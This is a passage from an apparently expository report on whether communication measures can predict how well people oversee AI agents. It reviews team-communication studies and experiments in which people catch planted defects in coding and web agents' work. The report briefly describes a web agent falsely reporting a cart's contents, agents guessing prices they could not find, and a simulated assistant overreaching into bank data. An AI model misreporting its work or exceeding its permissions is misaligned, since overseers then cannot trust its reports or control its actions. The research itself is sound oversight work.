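Pilots also have good reasons to be brief. Kanki (1998) notes that people who speak face to face leave things out because they share a situation. Kanki also notes that some sequences, such as a command followed by an acknowledgment, mostly reflect the captain's authority over the first officer. The linguist Krifka warns that banning pronouns or incomplete sentences in the cockpit would probably make talk too long and slow. An overseer and an agent do not sit in front of the same instruments, so a short message between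 them is riskier, because a phrase like "Fix that too" may refer to something only one of them has in mind.

An employer could introduce standard phrases into oversight, for example by requiring overseers to state what they checked before they can approve a change. Coders could then count missing statements as reliably as they count missing repetitions on the radio. But a statement would not prove that the overseer had done the check, whereas in a cockpit the other pilot is close enough to see whether anyone looked at the flaps.

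### From the cockpit to an AI agent

Both pilots have similar training and are aboard the aircraft, so the monitoring pilot can assume that the other wants to hear about a dangerous mistake. They can also check each other against information from outside the conversation. Both know the cleared altitude, and the altimeter shows the aircraft's actual altitude regardless of what the flying pilot says. The developer in the refund example relied on tests that the agent had run. For a similarly independent check, the developer would have needed to compare the new totals with the old ones on real data.

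First officers and overseers of AI agents also stay silent for different reasons. A first officer may notice a problem but hesitate to contradict the captain, which is why airlines train junior pilots to speak up. An overseer has authority over the agent and doesn't need to protect its professional pride. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed silent defects were confident that the code was fine, so they had no objection to hold back, and training them to be more assertive would not have helped.

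Baker and colleagues caution that communication between people and machines resembles human communication but is not the same. One difference is in one-person patterns, such as asking a question, waiting and then answering it alone. An overseer almost never has to do this, because a chat agent normally answers every question within seconds. If overseers were scored on how rarely they did this, nearly all of them would be rated excellent.

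It could be worth measuring the reverse case, where an agent asks its overseer a question, gets no reply, and continues on an assumption. In the log, this would look much like the exchanges in the weaker crews, with the overseer as the silent flying pilot. A script could easily find such cases if the agent records when it stopped waiting and what it assumed. To learn whether these cases predict missed errors, a researcher would have to plant some wrong assumptions and see which overseers later correct them.

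## Pooled studies and prediction from transcripts

Most of the crew studies were too small to estimate a modest correlation with any precision. A meta-analysis addresses this by combining the results of many studies. Another approach is to have a program search hundreds of transcripts for patterns that go with good performance. Researchers have used both approaches almost entirely on human teams, with task performance as the criterion.

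### Quality and frequency of communication

*Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) combined 150 studies of 9,702 teams. The average correlation between communication and performance was 0.27. It would be an estimated 0.31 if neither measure contained random error. Scores of real logs do contain that error, so 0.27 is the better guide to how well a score can predict performance in practice.

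| What the studies measured | Studies | Average correlation | Likely range across settings (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of communication | 150 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.59 |
| Quality | 78 | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| Frequency | 51 | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.51 |
| Information elaboration | 11 | 0.43 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Categories coded from transcripts | 13 | 0.17 | −0.23 to 0.63 |
| Objective counts, such as emails sent | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 (no variation found) |
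| Any kind, in teams that only met online | 14 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.35 |

The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation in about 80% of settings. For frequency, this range includes negative values, so in some settings teams that communicate more probably perform worse.

The advantage of quality (how clear and effective the communication is) over frequency was statistically significant. But researchers typically measure quality by asking team members whether they agree with statements such as "The group members contributed a lot of information during the group task", and people who know that their team did well may remember its discussions more favorably. That statement comes from a measure of information elaboration, which is how much members share information and work through it together. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, since studies in which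 observers rated the communication found a similar correlation (0.25, compared with 0.27 for self-ratings).

Message counts and anticipation ratios belong with the objective counts and coded transcripts, which had some of the weakest correlations. Overseers and agents also work together entirely through a computer, and the correlation for online teams was so small that it may be zero.

The correlation was stronger in teams whose members had worked together for longer. Type of task, team size and whether the team had a single leader made no significant difference.

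### What a correlation of 0.27 means for one team

The squared correlation, about 7% here, is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with communication. If performance scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and both measures follow a bell curve, the best prediction for a team whose communication score is one standard deviation above average is a performance score of 527. The team's actual score has a 95% chance of falling between about 338 and 716. For a team without a communication score, the range is 304 to 696, only slightly wider.

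If two teams are picked at random, the one with the better communication score will also perform better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For communication frequency, which has a correlation of 0.16 with performance, the figure is 55%.

Picking out the worst cases is harder still. Suppose the manager has 100 teams and reviews the ten with the lowest communication scores. Those ten will include about two of the ten weakest performers, compared with about one if the manager chose at random. The manager will miss the other eight or so and review stronger teams instead.

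A correlation of this size can still justify a training program, because a small average improvement across hundreds of teams may be worth the cost, but it can't justify a decision about one overseer. These figures also assume that the average correlation applies, whereas the correlation in the manager's workplace could fall anywhere in the wide range in the table.

### Sharing what only one member knows

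*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, found a stronger relationship, with a corrected correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and performance. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing unique information, which only one member had at the start, and 0.32 for openness, which is how broadly the team shared information regardless of who already knew it.

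Many of these studies used a "hidden profile", in which the experimenter gives each member different facts and the team can find the best answer only by combining them. The refund example has the same structure. The agent could have known which dates its program read, the developer presumably knew that the finance team needed the whole month, and either could have found the error by combining these facts. Sharing was most strongly related to performance in hidden-profile tasks with a demonstrably correct answer (0.53), although the difference from other tasks was uncertain.

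The choice of criterion mattered a great deal.

| Measure of performance | Studies | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the team | 4 | 0.51 |
| Quality of a decision | 31 | 0.45 |
| Objective results, such as profit or a simulation score | 8 | 0.21 |

Finding an error in an agent's work resembles reaching a correct decision, which is encouraging. But the number of errors caught is also an objective measure, and objective measures had the weakest relationship. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch warn that the advantage of unique information could come partly from differences in method. Studies of unique information often controlled who knew what in newly formed groups, while studies of openness relied more on questionnaires in existing teams.

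Groups also spent much more time on information that everybody already had, and shared less when their members differed more.

A follow-up covering 94 studies, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, found that working through technology made teams share more unique information but communicate less openly. This is mildly encouraging for people who supervise an agent by text, but an agent may differ from a remote colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) proposes that people need not build rapport or negotiate with an AI partner, so friendly conversation may help less, and task-focused messages more, than they do between people.

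Scoring unique information requires a list of who knew what beforehand. Experimenters have such a list because they hand out the facts, but nobody has one for a coding session. A partial substitute would be to compare the agent's record of its own actions with its messages, and count how many consequential choices it disclosed. Someone would still have to decide which choices were consequential.

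### Sorting teams by the words they use

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) let a program find the categories instead of defining them in advance. Their main data come from a simulated rescue in Minecraft, run for a US military research program. Each team of three had a medic to treat victims, an engineer to clear obstacles and a transporter to move people. Teams played two 17-minute trials, each beginning with two minutes of planning, and scored points for rescues. After removing duplicates, the researchers had transcripts of 222 trials by 111 teams.

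The method, also called TRIBE, has four steps:

1. Remove punctuation, numbers and very common words from each transcript, and count the words that remain.
2. Find groups of words that tend to occur in the same transcripts. These groups are called topics, and the researchers settled on 12.
3. Describe each trial by the share of its talk that belongs to each topic.
4. Put trials with similar shares into the same cluster. This produced eight clusters.

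*Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025), an earlier paper on the same trials, lists the most probable words in each topic. One topic has "green", "blue", "hallway", "victims" and "red", which sound like directions. Another has "yeah", "okay", "oh", "just" and "right".

The program had no access to the scores when it formed the clusters, yet the clusters differed in performance.

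| Cluster | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share that were a team's second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 635 | 131 | 86% |
| 2 | 617 | 128 | 71% |
| 3 | 614 | 170 | 71% |
| 4 | 608 | 149 | 89% |
| 5 | 554 | 133 | 9% |
| 6 | 502 | 147 | 16% |
| 7 | 470 | 123 | 16% |
| 8 | 421 | 116 | 47% |

Cluster membership accounted for 18.5% of the variation in scores after an adjustment for the number of clusters, much more than the 7% in the meta-analysis. But the top four clusters are nearly indistinguishable, with means within 27 points of each other and standard deviations of 128 or more.

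The last column shows that the top four clusters contain mostly second trials, and the next three contain almost entirely first trials. Teams tend to score higher on the second trial, when they know the game, and they probably also talk about it differently. The clusters could therefore predict scores partly because they separate first trials from second trials.

Jalal-Kamali and colleagues reply that the clusters separate first trials from second trials much better than the scores do. That is true, but it supports the concern that the clusters detect practice. Their regression combines first and second trials, and a better test would predict scores within each group separately.

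The lowest cluster is harder to attribute to trial order, because its 19 trials were split almost evenly between first and second. According to the 2025 paper, this cluster was associated with inactivity, little sharing of the workload and unbalanced communication. An observer might well have noticed such a team without a topic model.

### Accuracy at predicting the cluster

In the paper, the program correctly identified a trial's cluster 47% of the time from the first 10% of the transcript, compared with 15.8% for always guessing the largest cluster. Accuracy rose to 76% with 30% of the transcript and to 90% with half of it.

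These figures measure how accurately the program predicted the cluster it would assign after reading the whole transcript, so the 90% is not its accuracy at predicting performance. Accuracy on this task has to rise as the program reads more, because it has already seen a larger share of the transcript. The researchers had also derived the topics and clusters from these same complete transcripts, so the program was not working with new teams.

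Knowing each trial's cluster for certain would reduce the typical error in predicting its score by only about 10%. A warning based on the first tenth of the conversation would be less reliable.

The researchers later tried other ways of finding topics and clusters, and the best combination accounted for 25.4% of the variation. When they randomly shuffled the scores 1,000 times, it never exceeded 15.2%, so the relationship is very unlikely to be chance. But they chose this combination because it fitted these scores best, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. A simpler method based on word frequencies accounted for 6.7%. The obvious further comparisons are with trial order and total word count, which the 2025 paper found to be positively related to performance.

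Most of the teams also had an adviser, either one of six AI systems or a human. Teams moved between clusters in significantly different ways with each AI adviser than with no adviser, while the human adviser made no significant difference. If the difference is real, patterns found in teams without an AI may not hold once one joins. But the comparison is shaky because it spreads 252 moves per condition over 64 possible combinations of clusters.

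The groups were also spread unevenly across the clusters. Sixteen of the 28 trials without an adviser fell into the top three, compared with nine of 28 for one of the AI systems. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised teams were better to begin with. But the clusters are based on conversations held while the advisers were intervening, so the advisers may have caused the difference.

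### Other tasks and a language model

The researchers repeated the analysis on three more sets of transcripts.

| Task | Data | Variation in scores accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 222 trials, 111 teams | 18.5% |
| Finding and defusing bombs | 231 trials, 30 teams | 44.3% |
| Solving a logic puzzle about cards | 333 discussions | 14.8% |
| Ranking 15 items by usefulness after a plane crash | 28 discussions | 28.6%, not significant |

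In the bomb task, teams could talk only while planning in a shop, but could return there as often as they liked. The researchers suggest that this gave them more opportunity to show how they worked together. The high figure may also be due to each team supplying nearly eight trials on average. A skilled team with its own habits of speech would repeatedly appear in the same high-scoring cluster, even if those habits had nothing to do with its skill. Testing the method on new teams would show whether this explains the result.

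Jalal-Kamali and colleagues call the method domain-independent because the same steps work on any transcripts, but they had to derive new topics and clusters for each task. An employer who wanted to use the method on overseers would have to learn which clusters go with good results, and that would take a large set of transcripts from sessions with seeded errors, where the results are known.

The method's first step, removing common words, is also a poor fit for oversight. The lists of words to remove usually include "not", so "the totals match" and "the totals do not match" both become "totals match". A program given this text could still detect that a team is talking about totals, but not that someone has found an error.

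The researchers also tried Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from 2024 that can read whole sentences. When they asked it to look for patterns that might predict performance, it produced nothing informative. They then asked it to name the eight clusters. With little guidance, it gave every cluster a flattering name. After they explained that the names should reflect performance, it still called the worst cluster "Good Communication". It chose names such as "Chaotic Efforts" only when they supplied the ranking, and its name for the fourth cluster, "Rank-4 Team", just repeated the rank.

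This is weak evidence about what language models can do now. The researchers limit their conclusion to one model and a few prompts, and naming clusters is a different task from judging a team from a single transcript.

Labeling individual remarks is a more direct test. *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors* (Raut, Paromita and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from simulated space missions. The best models, versions of Llama 3.1, scored 68% when choosing between two labels and 44% when choosing between three. The scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%. Newer models would probably do better, but these scores are too low to rely on for judging one person.

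### Voice and meaning

Soares, Pyarelal and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Interpersonal Coordination Processes*, used sound as well as words. They define coordination, C, as the extent to which one person's state helps to predict another's. For pitch, loudness and two measures of unsteadiness in the voice, their model is roughly:

expected next value = (1 − C) × speaker's own last value + C × previous speaker's last value

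Each value is relative to that person's normal voice. Suppose the current speaker's pitch was last at its normal level (0), and the previous speaker's was two standard deviations above normal (2). The model predicts that the current speaker's pitch will be 0 if C is 0, and 0.5 if C is 0.25. The program estimates C for each second of the mission from the recordings.

The model can also use the meaning of remarks by counting certain pairs as evidence of coordination, such as a request for help soon followed by another player's response.

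The researchers tested the model on 36 teams doing the same rescue task. Twenty-seven came from the same data as TRIBE and took part from home, and nine worked together in a laboratory. They predicted each team's score from the other teams' data. The table shows the average error in points, on a scale from 0 to 950.

| Basis of the prediction | First mission, home | First mission, laboratory | Second mission, home | Second mission, laboratory |
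|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other teams' average score | 120 | 121 | 143 | 104 |
| Coordination from voice | 120 | 139 | 112 | 74 |
| Coordination from meaning | 125 | 132 | 146 | 125 |
| Coordination from both | 117 | 146 | 105 | 106 |

In the first mission, predictions from coordination were little or no better than guessing the average. In the second, using coordination measured from voice reduced the error by 22% for the home teams and 29% for the laboratory teams. Soares and colleagues suggest that teams were still learning the game in the first mission. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and only eight laboratory teams supplied usable data for each mission. For the laboratory teams, a simpler prediction from average voice measurements had an error of 86, too close to the error of 74 from coordination to tell which method predicts better.

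The model never predicted better than the average when it used only the meaning of what people said. Typed messages to an agent have no pitch or loudness, so meaning is the only part of the model that applies to them. The researchers acknowledge that their method of linking remarks was simple and may have missed deeper connections, so the failure may be due to the method rather than the words. The version they tested also assumes that everyone influences each other equally, which does not suit an overseer who gives orders to an agent.

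### What speech and text leave out

In the NASA paper *Trusted Communication*, Meszaros, Le Vie and Allen favor using language to assess teams of people and machines but describe several limits. A transcript leaves out tone, stress and gesture, which can change what a remark means. Speech-to-text software makes errors that carry over into the score. With more than two speakers, it may also be unclear who is addressing whom.

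Typed logs avoid transcription errors, but they lose vocal cues, such as hesitation when an overseer says "fine, go ahead". When one person supervises several agents in a shared channel, it is again hard to tell who is addressing whom. A reply of "yes" might approve any of the agents' requests.

The NASA researchers also tested whether language could predict success. They used transcripts from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges scored chatbots on how human they seemed. They built formulas from 34 conversations and applied them to an earlier year's contest. The better predictions correlated strongly with the judges' scores (about 0.7) but missed them by 15% to 17% on average. The researchers did not consider this accurate enough to use. How human a chatbot seems is also a poor measure of successful teamwork, and a worse measure of good oversight.

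*Using Speech Patterns to Model the Dimensions of Teamness in Human-Agent Teams* (Doherty, Spencer and colleagues, 2023) came closer to real work with an agent. It studied 21 teams, each made up of two people and a simple rule-based agent, that placed crime-prevention resources on a map. The researchers counted words in categories such as positive tone and reasoning, and looked at which categories occurred close together. They report that these patterns captured aspects of both teamwork and performance. People who used more positive words said they felt more positive (a correlation of 0.37). An overseer who has missed a silent defect may feel very positive, so a score that rises with positive feeling could rate that overseer too highly.

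The NASA paper's last concern is that many language tools give no reasons for their results. If such a tool rated an overseer as careless, neither the overseer nor the employer could tell whether the rating was based on missed errors, a blunt writing style or an unfamiliar dialect.

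## Experiments with people who supervise AI agents

A few recent experiments resemble oversight more closely than the studies of human teams do, because the researchers knew where the AI's errors were and recorded whether people caught them. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues is the most detailed, and it also traced where people's checking failed.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

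Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, such as totaling members' charges or removing duplicate names from a waiting list. When a participant asked for a change, the agent edited the file directly. The participant could then read or edit the code, run it on new inputs, question the agent, and run a set of hidden checks. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, but they were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

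The agent's first version was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the checks in two. Participants completed one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did another three.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

| Kind | Meaning | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work | Ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
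| Behavioral | Visible actions that seek or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's first output | Inspecting code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Finding and correcting the planted defect | Corrected or not |

Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 75% for a program that ignored refunds to 8% for one that merged classes scheduled back to back. A catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. The same was true in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

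### Where the checking broke down

The 71 cases divide into stages.

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Corrected it after all these steps | 26 | 9 | 17 |
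| Corrected it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

In the refund task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from each member's total. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants did no extra checking in only six of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its code without naming a concern. In five, the participant investigated a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognized the defect but failed to correct it.

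A score that rewarded any extra checking would have given full marks to 37 of the 43 participants who failed to correct the defect. The relevance of the checking was a much better predictor of whether participants corrected it. Of the 40 who checked a risk relevant to the task, 26 corrected the defect, compared with 2 of the other 31.

The two rounds differed in a similar way. Participants did extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but the share of defects they corrected rose from 28% to 51%. More of them tested something relevant in the second round, though the increase was not statistically significant. They also became better at interpreting what they saw. Of those who saw evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognized it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

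It isn't clear why they improved. Everyone saw their first-round results, so the study cannot separate the effect of that feedback from that of practice. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a hint that overseers seldom get at work.

### What a message log would have captured

Few of these differences would change a communication score. For example, asking the agent to check its code and asking whether a charge and an equal refund cancel out each count as one pull.

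Some participants also handed the checking to the agent. One copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Such requests can help if the person understands what the tests cover. They would look like active questioning in a message count whether or not the person understands this.

There were also few messages to score. The researchers coded 216 participant messages from a study with 216 tasks. If those were all the messages, participants sent an average of one per task, which is too few to calculate a meaningful turn pattern or determinism score.

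Reading the content of messages would help, but people do not label it very consistently. The researchers sorted messages by whether they asked for implementation, verification, explanation, diagnosis or correction. A second researcher independently coded a 24% sample and agreed with the first on 75% of it, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.632. Weighting gives partial credit for near misses, which is odd here because the labels have no obvious order.

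Judging whether a check could have revealed the defect is even harder, because the coder has to know what the defect was. An employer reading ordinary logs could easily mistake a careful test of the wrong risk for good oversight.

Counting who fixes errors can also be misleading. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced, caught and fixed errors in a scientific team. Across three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by a group of agents called "cogs", but personally made only one fix. The errors were not planted, so any that nobody noticed would be missing from the record.

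### Confidence, skill and recent failures

Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly change this.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at a given point. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases.

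Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants in the coding-agent study caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have raised them.

The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Neither reliably separated caught defects from missed ones. Answers to a simple question about Python skill separated them better. Beginners corrected 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. A communication score would be worth computing only if it improved on that question. Experience with AI agents did not predict who caught the defects.

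A recent failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, an overseer's catch rate depends partly on what the agent did a few minutes earlier, and a score from one short session could be misleading.

The evidence for it is weak. The first group had 12 people and the second had six. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Together the groups corrected 13 of 35 defects, or 37%, but the paper reports 40% for the same cases, which would be 14. If the extra correction belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%, and a simple exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.14.

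### Checking what a web agent did

Someone who asks an agent to compare prices or find a restaurant often has to check the result by reading through what the agent did, whereas a programmer can test code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of checking in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. The system displays a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

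In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a ticket price it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

Another participant wanted a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart held only two. A coder would count the false report as a push.

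In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary. They found 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

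The third study compared the existing display with a new one built around requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the existing display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The new display made people more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. The design may have contributed to this, because the display was based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

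### Does taking longer help people find errors?

Participants in the coding-agent study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the corrected tasks and 43% on the others. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes without typing, a difference that accounts for most of the extra five minutes.

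The successful participants' longer times could be partly a result of finding the defect, because the clock ran until the end of the task. Someone who found a defect had to fix it or explain it to the agent, wait for the new code, and test again, while someone who missed it could move on. Some successful participants probably did stop to read and think, but time without typing could also be time spent waiting for the agent.

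The third web-agent study largely avoids this problem because participants only had to judge the answer, not repair it.

| Study | What the time covers | Error found | Error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The whole task, including any repair | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, existing display | Until the verdict | 271 seconds | 252 seconds |
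| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | Until the verdict | 230 seconds | 234 seconds |

Without repairs, people spent about as long on checks where they missed an error as on checks where they found one. This makes it more likely that repairs explain a good part of the five-minute difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because the tasks were different, the sample was small, and a timer that turned red after five minutes may have cut the longest checks short.

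Time also varies with the task. The coding task that took longest, at 10.1 minutes on average, had a 50% catch rate. The shortest task took 6.1 minutes and had the highest catch rate, 75%. The task with the lowest catch rate, 8%, took 8.7 minutes. A minimum review time chosen for one of these tasks would be a poor choice for the others.

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a lag against seeded errors. In the experiment, 55 students wrote a program with a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students failed the check if they accepted a wrong line unchanged. The researchers measured the time from when a suggestion appeared to the student's first action, so the measure did not include time spent on repairs.

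Students who took longer on average tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 students, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation may not reflect careful reading, since a student who ignored every suggestion would pass every check. Slower students also passed slightly fewer of the program's tests (−0.17).

The share of suggestions that students accepted with the Tab key correlated much more strongly with failure (0.73). But students failed a check by accepting a wrong line, so anyone who accepted everything would fail every check. Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks, although running code is usually a good habit. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

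Slow decisions may also come from a general reluctance to accept AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to reject advice, whether it was wrong or correct. An overseer who behaves this way would score well on how many errors they catch but poorly on how much sound work they block.

### Approving actions one at a time

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured both figures. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying travel insurance.

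| | Approved every action | Approved actions flagged by a model | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Required actions went ahead in more than 90% of cases in the first two groups, so participants were not simply blocking everything. Participants asked to approve every action spent an average of 8 seconds on each request. Those who saw only flagged actions spent 12 seconds but did not block more. This comparison is imperfect because the model had already let through eight necessary actions, which were probably the easiest to approve.

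*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. In Yan's experiment, however, participants who set rules for the assistant saw far fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, yet approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they saw, compared with 40%. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and Yan found no reliable difference between the two groups in how much control people felt they had.

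Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the participants who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, between 84% and 100% approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Approving an action outside the instructions is less clearly a mistake than approving a wrong total, so an experiment that counts every such approval as a failure may underrate some overseers.

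### More messages and fewer edits

*Collaborating with AI Agents* is the largest experiment to record how people communicate with an agent. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people a human or an AI partner, and each pair had 40 minutes to produce advertisements in a shared online workspace. The AI partner used GPT-4o and could send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement.

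People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits than people with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work, while a human partner did 50% on average. Judged by message count, people working with an AI would seem more involved even though they did less of the writing themselves, so message counts from human teams are a poor baseline for overseers. Doing less of the writing isn't necessarily a problem, since directing an agent is a reasonable way to use one.

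Praise for an AI's work may be a sign that the person supervising it is less involved. When people praised the AI's work, the AI's share of the text written around that time rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praising human partners had no significant effect.

Pairs that devoted a higher share of their messages to the task tended to produce lower-rated text when both members were human, but higher-rated text when one was an AI. The association was small, with ten percentage points more task-focused messages corresponding to about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt that a score developed on human teams will mean the same thing when one member is an AI.

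The study cannot show whether the people who sent more messages were better overseers, because the researchers planted no errors and measured the number, quality and variety of the advertisements rather than how well people supervised the agent. They also tested the advertisements on the social media platform X to measure the public's response, and those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

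### Lag, turns and volunteered information

No experiment appears to have calculated turn patterns, anticipation ratios, coordination scores or determinism for people supervising an AI agent and compared them with the seeded errors those people caught. The closest test of lag is the study of students and single-line suggestions, which involved a code-completion tool, not an agent.

Two experiments come close to testing the effect of volunteered information, because they gave people extra information. The new display in the web-agent study added requirements, assumptions and links to evidence, but participants found the same number of wrong answers with it as without it. Kaufman and Murali added written explanations to some of the assertions and found no overall benefit. Neither experiment measured an anticipation ratio, and in both, the AI's mistakes could carry over into the extra information.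 Still, the results give little support to the idea that overseers catch more errors when they receive more unrequested information.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded prompts, replies and times, so someone could calculate several of the scores from their data. The results would be very rough, because each person faced only two silent defects and could catch none, one or both. Ten or more defects per person would separate good overseers from poor ones much better.

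Planting that many errors can also change how participants behave. They corrected nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their first results, and some said they had begun to look for traps. An experiment with enough errors to measure individuals well may therefore measure how people behave when they expect errors, and most people behave differently when an agent has worked well for weeks.

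## Records of AI agents in everyday use

Companies that sell agents hold logs of millions of ordinary sessions, in which people supervise agents as they normally would. Unlike experiments with seeded errors, these logs come with no list of the agent's mistakes, so analysts count what users did and infer from that how well they supervised.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the most detailed analyses, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The analysis covers use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of the API through which other companies' software uses the models.

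### What Anthropic counted

In this analysis, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

| Count | Result | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no manual approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Users come to trust the agent |
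| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, around 9% for experienced users | Experienced users monitor actively |
| Clarification questions from the agent | More than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest | The agent has some sense of its own uncertainty |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December | Users grant more autonomy and get better results |

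Anthropic explains the first two results as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

### Good news in both directions

Anthropic treats both rising interruptions and falling interventions as good signs. Both readings could be right, because the counts cover different people and probably different acts. At an interruption rate of 9% of turns, a session would need 60 turns to reach the staff figure of 5.4, so that figure presumably includes other kinds of human input. But if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, these counts cannot be used to rank overseers without independent evidence of how well they did.

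Anthropic offers such evidence for the staff sessions, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session with an undetected defect can look successful. Anthropic did not compare any of the four counts with the errors that users missed.

The rise in interruptions may have other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings steered beginners towards approving each action. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who stopped after ten.

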